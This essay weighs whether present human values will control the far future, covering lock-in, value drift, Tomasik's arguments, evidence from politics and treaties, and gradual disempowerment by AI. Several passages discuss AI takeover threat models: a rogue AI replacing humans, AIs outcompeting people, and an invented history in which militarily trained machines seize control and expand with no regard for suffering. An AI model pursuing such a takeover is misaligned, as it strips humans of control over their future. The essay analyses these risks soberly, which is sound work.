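# Do human values control the far future?

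## What it means for values to control the future

People have long used constitutions, scriptures, trusts and schools to try to determine how later generations will live. Whether such efforts could shape the world thousands or even billions of years from now is an open question. Some writers hold that human values have rather little influence even today and that other values will probably replace them. Others hold that technology, especially artificial intelligence, may soon allow some set of values to persist almost indefinitely. These writers disagree partly about facts and partly because they use words such as "values", "control" and "lock-in" differently.

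John Adams, later the second president of the United States, made an early claim of this kind in 1787, when he predicted that the new American institutions would "not wholly wear out for thousands of years" (quoted in Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*). In the preface to his *Defence of the Constitutions*, he stated the principle he had in mind, that the people's liberties cannot survive unless the executive power is separate from the legislative. In his conclusion, which Liberty Fund reproduces as *John Adams predicts a glorious future for America under the new Constitution*, he wrote that the fate of future millions was "certainly to be influenced, perhaps decided" by his own generation. If Adams had wanted his principle to hold in a million years, what would have to be true for him to get his way?

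### Influence and control

Values are what a person or society ultimately cares about, as distinct from beliefs about how to get it. Adams's principle contains both, because he valued liberty and believed that the separation of powers protects it. If a later society found a better safeguard for liberty and abolished the separate executive, it would still share his value but not his theory of government.

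"Influenced" and "decided" are also different claims. Influence means making some difference to an outcome, while control means making the outcome match one's values across a wide range of circumstances. Leaving a window open influences a room's temperature, but a working thermostat controls it, because the room ends up at 20 degrees whether the day is hot or cold. Adams's generation clearly had influence. Showing that it had control would require evidence that American government would still have the shape it wanted if the wars, elections and inventions of the next two centuries had gone quite differently.

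Everyone can influence the future without anyone controlling it. Assadi's example is the rise of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming peoples grew more numerous and tended to win when they fought foragers for territory. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were worse fed and more diseased, and most people would probably not have chosen the change. The mechanism was selection, in which variants that grow or copy themselves faster make up more of a population over time, whether or not anyone wants it. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

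### Whose values count as human values

The phrase "human values" has at least three readings, and the answer to the question depends on which one a writer has in mind.

Taken literally, "human values" means the values of the people alive now, and those conflict. The essayist Brian Tomasik (2017) lists disputes that no ideal society could settle to everyone's satisfaction, such as whether people should be free to do evil and whether nature enthusiasts may run simulations in which animals graphically kill one another. Another is whether a civilisation should fix its values at all, since some people would find any permanent fixing dystopian and others would see the alternative as the slow loss of everything they care about. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested that a well-designed AI could prevent the disasters that everyone opposes and leave people to differ over the equivalent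 of pizza toppings. Tomasik replies that many human values are in active conflict in a way that tastes in toppings are not. If he is right, the values of everyone alive now cannot all control the future, and at most some people's values can.

Control could also mean that the future reflects a compromise among those values. Assadi accepts this reading and counts a future as chosen even if it leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied, provided it falls within the range of bargains open to the dominant actors beforehand. A deal among a few governments or companies could meet this standard even if most of humanity had no part in negotiating it. Tomasik expects something like that, with wealth and influence determining how much each party's values count, regardless of the agreement's stated terms. He also doubts that the mix of values in charge at the end would look much like today's.

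On the last reading, human values are whatever our descendants come to endorse. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from calamity, would debate the nature of the good life before doing anything irreversible. He thinks this would be worth many centuries, according to a passage Overcoming Bias quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. Even a very large change in values is compatible with human control on this reading, because the debate was meant to produce such a change.

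Endorsement by descendants is too easy a test by itself, though. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill points out that a future dictator might be able to design a population that sincerely approves of the regime. Those descendants would pass the test. The problem is that the people who came before them would not have approved of how they came to hold their values.

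Value drift is a change in the values guiding a person, society or machine that the earlier holders of those values would not endorse, even on reflection. Tomasik allows that people today might approve of some future shifts, because posthuman descendants may be wiser and have better moral arguments, but not of shifts that come from evolutionary pressure or social disorder. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he defines goal preservation as preventing goals from drifting except where the current goals support the change. Marriage vows, corporate charters and the clause in Germany's Basic Law that forbids any amendment removing the principles of human dignity and democracy are modest attempts at it. A society that achieves goal preservation can still change its mind a great deal if open-mindedness was among its original goals.

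The test is hard to apply to real cases. Tomasik observes that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion, sexual freedom and gender equality. Their initial horror wouldn't establish whether these changes were drift, because the definition depends on what they would think on reflection. A peasant who learned what later generations learned might come to accept gender equality but never irreligion. Nobody can test this, so calling any particular historical change "drift" involves some guesswork.

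Whether human values control the future depends heavily on which meaning we use. In one hypothetical case, a civilisation of digital minds a million years from now protects every creature able to suffer, and has done away with nations, families and worship. Most people alive now would say that their values had lost. The outcome also looks like a failure as a compromise, since many religious believers would never have agreed to it. Human values in the reflective sense did control the outcome if the civilisation reached it through arguments that people today would accept on hearing them, but not if minds of that type happened to copy themselves fastest, even though the two civilisations could be identical in every other respect.

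Tomasik calls it a semantic dispute whether humans control a future in which values have drifted. That seems right about the label, but the choice of definition still has practical consequences. Someone who wants a particular creed to survive has reason to entrench it, while someone who wants good reflection to prevail has reason to stop anyone from entrenching values too early.

### Five views of the long run

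Whether present values can matter also depends on what sort of process the future is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, set out five possible claims about intelligent life from Earth:

- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within the next million years.
- Under Darwinian pressures, intelligent life will spread throughout the stars and evolve rapidly toward maximal reproductive fitness.
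- Moral reflection will reliably drive intelligent life to some specific higher goal, such as the greatest happiness of all creatures.
- The choices of intelligent life are deeply uncertain, and at no point will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- Societies will be able to stabilise many of their features for millions or trillions of years, in many different shapes, so that early events decide which shape lasts.

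If extinction is nearly certain, present values can matter for a million years at most. If everything evolves toward maximal reproduction, present values may affect how soon life reaches that state, but selection has already determined the outcome.

If the future converges on a higher goal, the final outcome might be exactly what people today would want on reflection, and in that sense it would match human values. But it would match them whatever anyone did now, so this falls short of control as defined above, which requires making the outcome match. The difference may not matter to someone who cares only about the result.

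If the future is permanently unpredictable, people still have plenty of influence over it but no way to direct it. Every action has lasting consequences, but they soon become impossible to foresee. Adams, for example, could have changed the year one million without knowing how. Writers on the long-term future call this loss of predictability "washing out", meaning that an action's effects fade until the action no longer predictably changes the long run.

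The remaining view is that many stable outcomes are possible. It is the only one of the five on which a person could now aim at some feature of the far future and have a real chance of affecting it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such outcomes would be feasible if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, but they grant that one could reasonably argue that extinction, maximal reproduction or moral convergence is the probable end even if stability is possible. They also grant that almost no one may want to build an institution whose goals its makers could never revise.

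One of their reasons for expecting things to settle eventually is statistical. If a society that hasn't settled has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then given enough time it will almost surely enter one. This yearly chance is called a hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability of remaining unsettled after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. If *h* were one in a thousand (a made-up number), that probability would be about 37% after 1,000 years and roughly 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. The argument relies on the assumption that the yearly chance is fixed. If it started at one in a thousand and halved every century, the society would have about an 82% chance of never settling.

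Even if values eventually stabilise, the ones that last may not be ours. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, found it "far from clear" that human values will shape the settlement of space. Baumann (2019), in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, worried that the values of future actors would change many times before any steady state, and put the chance of a steady state within 1,000 years at under 50%, assuming no extinction. He also doubted at the time that advanced AI was close, and he allowed that rapid technological change could fit thousands of years' worth of history into a much shorter span.

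### What lock-in means

Values could stop changing if a single power held them in place. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a world in which all advanced cultures accepted fundamentally the same values. A government of Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

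A singleton and a lock-in of values can each exist without the other. A democratic world republic might change its aims at every election. Conversely, several rival powers might each keep their own values for ever under defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them.

Writers disagree about how to define lock-in. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) says that losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Finnveden and colleagues quote a definition of his under which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This is close to the everyday sense of the phrase, but they don't use it because it requires saying for whom change is impossible and which options that person or machine really has. Suppose a government builds AI guardians whose goal is to preserve its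 constitution. The guardians have the power to tear it up but never will, so it is unclear whether change is impossible. Ord's own scheme includes a similar case. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, lists the three kinds of permanent dystopia he distinguishes. In one of them, people misguidedly want the world they have, and their wishes are a large part of what keeps them there.

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this definition to the values of powerful actors. Before a lock-in event, these actors might have ended up with many different values. Afterwards, their values all come from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely ever to come from outside it. For example,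 if ten value systems each had a 10% chance of prevailing, and only two had any real chance after a war, the war was a lock-in event even though the winner was still unknown.

The uncertainty here is what remains in the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still has to treat things like the weather as random. If it meant ordinary ignorance, reading a good history book could reduce it and so count as lock-in.

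This definition avoids asking who could change what, but it has a drawback its authors acknowledge. It treats a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions the same as the settled view of a society that has reflected for ages and would still listen to a new argument, but is unlikely to hear one that changes its mind. That difference is surely important for Ord's purposes. Neither definition specifies whose values win. A machine that nobody intended to empower could lock in its own values, in which case human values would not have controlled the future.

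MacAskill considers the uncertainty-based definition the best available but still finds "lock-in" an awkward term. To most people it suggests a trap with no exit, which leaves out rulers who could change course but won't. Defining it as a state that persists is also a problem, since a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, or might pass a turning point that shapes everything later while its institutions keep changing. And if lock-in means a "significant" reduction in "notable" uncertainty, there is no sharp line between it and lesser cases. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent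 AI that does what its makers intend. Even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition, which country won could still make the long-run future better or worse.

This is a claim about lasting influence, which is weaker than control. MacAskill thinks even the American founders might turn out to qualify. Their liberal values have persisted in modified form for over 250 years, and if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have steered the long-term future in a direction they would have preferred. Predictability is the doubtful condition here, because the effect would depend on a technological race that nobody in 1787 could have foreseen.

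## Tomasik's argument from the present to the far future

Tomasik thinks it very unlikely that present human values, the American founders' included, will last into the far future. He gives his reasons across several essays, and together they amount to this argument:

1. Human-centred values, meaning those of people today, have only a mild influence over how the world develops now.
2. Power over the world has changed hands many times.
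3. There is no good reason to expect human-centred values to gain firm control later.
4. So human-centred values probably won't control the far future.

The first premise is a reconstruction, but Tomasik comes close to stating it in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He writes that economic growth "has had a life of its own" and that people often can't stop a technology even when they try collectively, as with nuclear weapons. He also compares the economy to a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because the economy behaves roughly as if its goal were output, though no one in it directly holds that goal.

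Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, gives human values a larger role. He calls the present an "age of spandrels", a spandrel being a by-product of evolution that selection did not favour. Most of what now changes the world, such as science, art and social norms, comes from inherited human tendencies and does little to help anyone survive. He thinks Earth's future now depends on random quirks of how people feel and act more than it did at most times in the history of life. This is hard to reconcile with a "mild influence", though it fits the narrower claim that nobody has much control. For example, a taste for sugar reshaped the Atlantic world, but hardly anyone who put sugar in their tea intended that. The passage also leaves open the gloomier possibility that human values have about as much influence now as they ever will.

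Many historical cases support the second premise. Tomasik's examples include invasive species displacing native ones, Europeans displacing Native Americans, China losing and regaining its place as a superpower, and Internet Explorer displacing Netscape. He thinks machines could take over in a similar way, first by trading with humans, then by out-producing them, and finally by accumulating political power. But apart from the invasive species, these examples all involve humans displacing other humans. Anyone who wanted Native American ways of life to govern North America lost nearly everything, but the continent's future still included families, music and friendship. The history of conquest is therefore strong evidence that no particular people's values are safe, but much weaker evidence that human values in general will lose out.

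On the third premise, Tomasik himself gives some reasons to expect firmer control of some sort. Rational agents have a strong incentive to protect their goals, and a digital ruler, unlike a human king, could reprogram its servants to want to obey. He even thinks competition will probably end one day in a singleton, either because one faction wins or because the factions strike a stable deal. But he doubts that human-centred values will be in charge.

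### The conditions human values would have to meet

Tomasik thinks that carrying out human values would require a singleton that isn't a blind optimiser pursuing some objective humans find pointless. The singleton would also have to keep its values stable while it modified itself, and its designers would have to care about human values more than about their own gain. If, for illustration, each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, there would be about a 24% chance that all four held.

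Human minds in digital form might not solve the problem of stability. According to *The future of values*, the best scenario for human values surviving far into an age of artificial minds may be brain emulation, in which the first such minds are close copies of human ones. The essay still predicts that this scenario would be short-lived, because people in a competitive world would have both the motive and the technology to alter the copies to make them more useful.

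It is less clear that human values need a singleton at all. Tomasik draws this condition from *The Future of Human Evolution*, where Bostrom argues only that if undirected evolution would lead somewhere terrible by default, then avoiding disaster would require controlling evolution, and so would require a singleton. Bostrom adds that we have no strong reason to accept or reject that assumption about evolution. Assadi also thinks that strong agreements between states, or a strong advantage for defenders, could in principle avoid the disaster without a world government. Even a singleton might not be enough. Tomasik reports that the researcher Caspar Oesterheld suggested an AI ruling all of Earth might still fear competition from extraterrestrials, and might hurry to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals.

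Some people hope that none of this matters, since a sufficiently intelligent being would discover the moral truth and act on it. Tomasik doubts that there is a moral truth, because the simplest account of the world doesn't need one. He also questions why a superintelligence would care about it, since many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway. The second reply seems stronger, because it works even if there is a moral truth.

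### The chance that other forces win

In calculating whether humanity should settle space, Tomasik uses Q for the probability that non-compassionate forces win control of the process. This might happen if evolutionary pressure distorts compassionate values beyond recognition, or if a rogue AI replaces humans and pursues arbitrary goals across the cosmos.

The calculation uses made-up units of suffering. Settlement guided by human values causes 0.5 units, and settlement by a random extraterrestrial civilisation causes 1, on the supposition that humans are more compassionate than the average civilisation. P is the probability that extraterrestrials would later settle our region of the universe if Earth did not. If human values were certain to guide Earth's expansion, then expanding would cause less expected suffering than staying at home whenever P was above 0.5. But if non-compassionate forces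 win, Earth's expansion is as bad as anyone else's, and the expected suffering from it becomes

1 × Q + 0.5 × (1 − Q) = 0.5 + 0.5Q.

If Q is 0.5, the total is 0.75, so expansion is better only if P exceeds 0.75. If Q is 0.8, P must exceed 0.9. Tomasik finds even 0.75 hard to defend, given how uncertain everyone is about why we see no extraterrestrials.

He chose 0.5 "for concreteness", so it is a placeholder more than an estimate. He added that it seemed "plausibly too low", given how many times the dominant powers on Earth have been overthrown. Those past upheavals make another one likely, but they leave open whether the next winner will lack compassion. Suppose there is a 95% chance of at least one more change of power before space settlement, a 25% chance that whoever ends up on top after that is non-compassionate, and no chance of this if today's powers stay in place. Q would then be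 about 0.24, even though another upheaval is very likely.

So a lot depends on what the winners will be like. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik starts by assuming that the balance of egoists and altruists among the powerful will be roughly the same as among today's elites, many of whom he describes as mildly altruistic but mostly self-serving. Whether such people count as a "non-compassionate force" makes an enormous difference to Q, and he doesn't settle it. He is more pessimistic about a future in which resources run short and Darwinian competition fully returns. He thinks concern for the powerless would probably fade in that case.

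### From weak control now to weak control later

People's present inability to achieve what they want is a good guide to the future only if its causes persist. For many centuries people wanted to get rid of smallpox but could do very little about it. Judging by that record alone, anyone would have predicted that the disease would never disappear. Then a vaccine and an international campaign removed the cause of the failure, and the disease was gone by 1980.

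Assadi makes a similar point about coordination. For most of history, nobody had the technology to create a world government able to solve global problems. Stone Age foragers, for example, could not have met to decide whether the whole species should take up farming. So the fact that humanity did not choose much of its past is limited evidence about whether it will choose its future.

Still, the comparison with smallpox makes humanity look more capable than it is, because nobody defended smallpox, whereas some states want to keep their nuclear weapons. The essay *Future Influence Is Hard* argues that long-term influence almost always runs through intervening events, so people who can't see how to affect the next era are even less likely to affect the ones after it. If that is right, present weakness matters for a reason that simple extrapolation misses, which is that people who control rather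 little now would have to build the institutions that control a great deal later. How far this supports Tomasik depends on whether cooperation is getting easier faster than competition is getting fiercer, and I doubt that anyone has a good measure of either.

### The mammal's tail and the burden of proof

Tomasik asks readers to imagine a small mammal that lived 50 million years ago and could read and do science. It studies its ancestors, finds that mammals' tails have been getting longer since the dinosaurs died out (a trend Tomasik made up), and concludes that they will keep getting longer indefinitely. A person today might notice that over the past few centuries people have become less deliberately cruel and have come to care about a wider range of beings, and might likewise conclude that the future will be highly compassionate. Tomasik thinks both trends were plausibly "historical footnotes"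 with essentially no bearing on the world of the year one million.

Tomasik assumes by default that our descendants will differ from us as much as we differ from those early mammals, and that their values will differ just as much. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that "this time is different". He also mentions the end-of-history illusion, people's tendency to expect that they will change less in the future than they have in the past.

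This argument works well against someone who extrapolates moral progress from a few hundred years of data. But "power keeps changing hands" is also a trend, and the mammal's mistake was to assume that a trend would continue. Tomasik could answer that organisms have been displacing one another for billions of years, and that older patterns deserve more trust than recent ones. That is a fair answer, but old patterns do break when something new becomes possible. For hundreds of millions of years no animal left the atmosphere, and then several did within a lifetime of the first powered flight. If the future is as strange as Tomasik expects, how power works might change too.

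Tail length may also be a poor stand-in for values. The mammals of 50 million years ago presumably looked after their young, and we still do, so something they cared about has lasted. This doesn't suggest that we can control which values last, because selection preserved the trait, not anything the mammals did. But it counts against the idea that everything in a mind is as easily lost as a tail.

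The burden of proof also depends on how strong the claim is. It would take a lot of evidence to show that liberal values will govern the galaxy in a million years, but much less to show that they have a 5% chance of doing so, and someone might still think that chance well worth working for. Tomasik shows some of this caution in *The Future of Darwinism*. He expects large changes but is wary of arguments for any particular one, since it is often easy to invent convincing arguments for two contradictory conclusions.

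### The Copernican argument

The Copernican principle is the rule that one should not assume one's own position is special. Tomasik applies it to values. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, so he thinks it would be very surprising if humans of the 21st century "happened to be the special ones" whose values lasted for billions more.

The strength of this argument depends on which group we compare ourselves with. If the group is every generation of our species so far, the chance of randomly drawing ours is about 1 in 12,000. If it is every form of life that has ever existed, the chance is far lower. But neither trilobites nor medieval peasants had any means of making their values permanent, so including them makes our chance of doing so look smaller than it is.

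A better group would be the generations that have, or nearly have, the means to make values permanent. Most of these may lie in the future, which seems to support Tomasik's argument, since later generations will have better tools than ours. But values can become permanent only once, so the capable generations don't all have the same chance of making them so. Suppose each has a 10% chance if no earlier one has succeeded. The first then has a 10% chance overall, while the tenth has only about a 4% chance, because an earlier generation has probably already succeeded. The earliest capable generation would therefore be special. The Copernican rule can't settle whether ours is that generation, because that depends on technology.

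Tomasik also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a random draw. If you believe you are the smartest person alive, you are almost certainly wrong, because far more people could believe this than could be right. The same may be true of people who believe their values will be the ones that last. This is a sound warning to anyone as confident as Adams was in his own constitution, but it has less force against someone with specific evidence. The reigning world chess champion, for example, can reasonably think he may be the best player alive. An argument for permanence depends on the evidence for a mechanism that would make values last, and the Copernican point is mainly a reason to demand good evidence.

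### Whether flux ends, and what it leaves behind

Even if values have always changed, that doesn't show they always will. Tomasik gives the example of a golf ball that rolls around at random until it happens to fall into a hole, where it stays unless an outside force knocks it out. Goal preservation could be such a hole, since a civilisation that robustly achieved it would tend to keep it. He adds that the ball might never fall into a hole, or might be easily knocked out of one.

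If the yearly chance of entering a permanent state is fixed at some p above zero, the hazard-rate argument makes entry almost certain eventually, with a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^n within n years. But we can infer little about p from past upheavals. Suppose states have competed for 5,000 years without a permanent winner. If p were 0.0006, a run that long would have had about a 5% chance, so we can't comfortably rule out a value that high. Yet the same p would imply a 45% chance of a permanent state within the next thousand years. A p of exactly zero also fits the record, so we can't tell from history whether conquest will end.

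Tomasik accepts most of this but replies that goal preservation, though it may well happen one day, may come too late. Values could drift so far beforehand that the ones that become permanent would be almost completely alien to present-day humans. Near certainty that values will settle therefore gives no reassurance about which values they will be.

To see the force of this argument, let s be the yearly chance that values become permanent, and let a be the yearly chance that alien values displace human ones. Suppose, generously, that human values are in charge today and that once displaced they never return. If both chances are small and constant, the probability that human values are still in charge when values become permanent is about s/(s + a). If s is one in 1,000 and a is one in 200, that probability is one in six, and it stays the same if both chances are ten times larger. Faster technological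 progress therefore helps human values only if it raises s by a larger factor than a. Tomasik suspects that AI could make values drift considerably faster, since a machine's goals are easier to edit than a brain's.

The timing of advanced AI therefore matters to his case. In a 2015 update to his essay on AI and future suffering, written before the first large language models, Tomasik leaned towards the view that AI would develop slowly over the coming century and that AGI was very far away. If AGI arrives much sooner, values will have less time to drift before someone has the tools to fix them in place. The argument would still apply, because the machines' own values might be alien to ours, but slow drift over many centuries would no longer be the main worry.

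The same essay contains an invented history in which flux ends and human values lose anyway, though he expects most of it to be wrong. Armies train AI systems like children, teaching them norms and loyalties. China wins a war against the United States in 2085, and by 2100 the world moves too fast for humans to help run it. The machines keep people around out of "filial piety" and debate what to do next. Because of their militaristic upbringing, they decide to extend China's empire across the galaxy. They don't find a reliable way to preserve their goals until 2125, and they spread into space with no concern for the vast numbers of animals and robots that suffer in their simulations. The machines' ambitions grew out of what their trainers had taught them, but the trainers had wanted them to defend a country.

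## How far human values steer the world today

The premise that human-centred values have only a mild influence now is the easiest step in Tomasik's argument to check. The informative cases are those in which people's wishes conflict with competition or profit, as when Britain abolished its profitable slave trade. Other outcomes that people like may not be evidence against the premise. For example, a baker who cared only about money would still sell bread that people enjoy. If the outcome in such a conflict follows people's wishes, values have real influence. If it keeps following them when circumstances change or somebody cheats, that is some evidence of control.

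### Two successes and a failure

In 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about two million. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, so rivalry between great powers doesn't always stop them from getting something they both want. But nobody had to give up much. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the world has saved more than that every year since on vaccination and treatment. The campaign is therefore good evidence that people can coordinate, but weaker evidence that their values can override their financial interests.

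The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a harder case, because companies were making money from the chemicals it restricted. The best known, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Every member state of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and use of the substances it covers has fallen by about 99%. According to a 2022 assessment for the UN, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by around 2040. The negotiators succeeded partly by changing what was profitable, since the treaty limited members' trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Some chemical companies also had substitutes to sell, which made the restrictions easier to accept.

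A later episode looks like control in the thermostat sense, because some people pushed the outcome off course and others corrected it. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and global emissions soon fell again.

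Industrial animal farming is the obvious counterexample. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that tens of billions of animals live in misery each year, and argues that their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing from modern growth. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, about half of US adults said they would support a ban on factory farming, yet only a few per cent of Americans are vegetarian. In 2008 about 63% of California's voters backed a measure against cages too small for a hen to spread her wings, although fewer than one in ten eggs on sale in the United States at the time was cage-free.

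People could consistently vote for the measure and then buy the cheaper eggs, because one shopper's choice costs that shopper money and changes almost nothing about how farms operate, whereas a law binds everyone. After several states passed such laws and large retailers made similar promises, the cage-free share of American laying hens rose to about 40% by 2024. So concern for hens had some influence once people could express it in ways other than shopping. Still, telling a pollster that you support a ban requires no sacrifice, so the survey may overstate how much people care. The number of animals on the world's farms has also kept growing.

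Forethought also lists how the world today looks from other moral outlooks. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, followers of most religions see a majority of humanity following the wrong faith or none, and socialists see extreme inequality. None of these groups controls the world. But many of the outcomes they deplore exist because other people want them, so the list is better evidence that human values conflict than that they have little influence. Animal farming is different because hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, and their suffering is a side effect of the demand for cheap meat.

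### Who gets their way in American politics

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page tried to measure how much influence ordinary citizens have on their government. They took 1,779 cases from 1981 to 2002 in which a national survey had asked whether people favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each case they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars and served as a stand-in for the truly wealthy. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side, using a logarithmic scale so that each additional group counted for less. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

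Considered alone, the middle group's preferences were clearly related to policy, with a coefficient of 0.64 on a preference scale from 0 to 1. When the model also included the affluent and interest groups, that coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. With the other actors held neutral, a proposal had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30% regardless of how many people in the middle group supported the proposal. Business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups, and their positions were slightly negatively correlated with the average citizen's.

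Ordinary Americans still often got what they wanted, because their preferences correlated highly with those of the affluent (0.78). Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". Peter Enns (2015) replied in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even when the two groups differ in how much they support a policy, they tend to rank policies in a similar order, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still mostly do what ordinary Americans wanted.

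Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard error with 185 cases is nearly four percentage points.

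The replies are mainly about outcomes, while Gilens and Page were making a claim about causes. People in the middle don't control a policy that they get only because the affluent happen to want it too. The 185 disagreements are evidence about causes, because they are where a dominant affluent class should have won most clearly, and it barely won. But they aren't decisive, because a policy with 52% support in one group and 48% in the other counts as a disagreement, and even a large difference in power might not show up in cases that close.

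The pattern isn't only American. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2021), in *Not Just Money*, found that German policy between 1980 and 2013 also followed the preferences of the better-off more than those of the poor, although private donations matter much less in German politics. Persson and Sundell (2024), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, compared a large number of countries and found that policy matched the preferences of the rich slightly better than those of others.

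The dispute is mostly about whose values count, but Tomasik's premise concerns human values in general, which include those of the rich. Two other numbers in Gilens and Page bear more directly on whether anyone's values count. Their full model accounts for only about 7% of the variation in whether a change happened. Crude measures probably explain part of why the figure is so low, but it leaves plenty of room for accident and procedure. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Gilens and Page attribute this partly to obstacles that the designers of the American system deliberately built into it, including the separation of powers. Adams wanted that separation, so the public's weakness today partly reflects his generation's lasting influence.

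### Why institutions serve people at all

Governments and markets serve ordinary people better than one would expect from how little direct say people have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" with what people want, for two reasons. People steer these systems explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they would fail if they neglected people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI takes over most of the work, both mechanisms weaken, even if no AI tries to seize power.

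Human values steer the economy because people earn wages by making things for one another, and their spending directs production towards what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and workers moved into others. AI that could do nearly all cognitive work might leave them no other jobs to move into, and firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would tend to lose to firms that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make replacement even more likely.

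Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder and a harsher outcome. In "relative disempowerment", people live well on capital income or state payments, but most economic activity no longer involves them much. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

Culture has also depended on people, since ideas and customs have needed human minds to spread. A harmful ideology could still thrive, but one that ruined its followers usually disappeared when their communities failed. Machines that write, share and select cultural material would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models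 from other companies could then reproduce the persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the persona spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and apply the laws. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can use their discretion. On this account, governments extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated troops. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources, as a sign of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the comparison to a state funded by taxes on AI capital, and argues that legislators should tax AI now, before governments lose their reasons to care what citizens need.

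That paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have stayed prosperous and kept the vote. The Gulf states are therefore better evidence for the worry about lost influence than for the worry about lost welfare, and Norway's experience suggests that well-established institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work.

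Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to correct another only shifts the burden. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their wages, those people would have no taxes to withhold and would depend more on a government that needs them less. Companies can also use their profits to shape law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

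Later work has looked at where the process would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business and their work expresses different values from the work of unaided people, important work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs.

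### Objections from both directions

The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* (2026) questions the starting assumption that today's institutions are fairly aligned with people. It cites Gilens and Page and a rise in the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy, from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. It raises the same objection to Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a model in which people delegate to AI because it is more efficient, lose their own abilities as a result, and end up unable to resist. If the essay is right, AI would speed up a decline that began without it. But literacy scores are a poor measure of whether institutions serve people, and the replies to Gilens and Page weaken the essay's other evidence.

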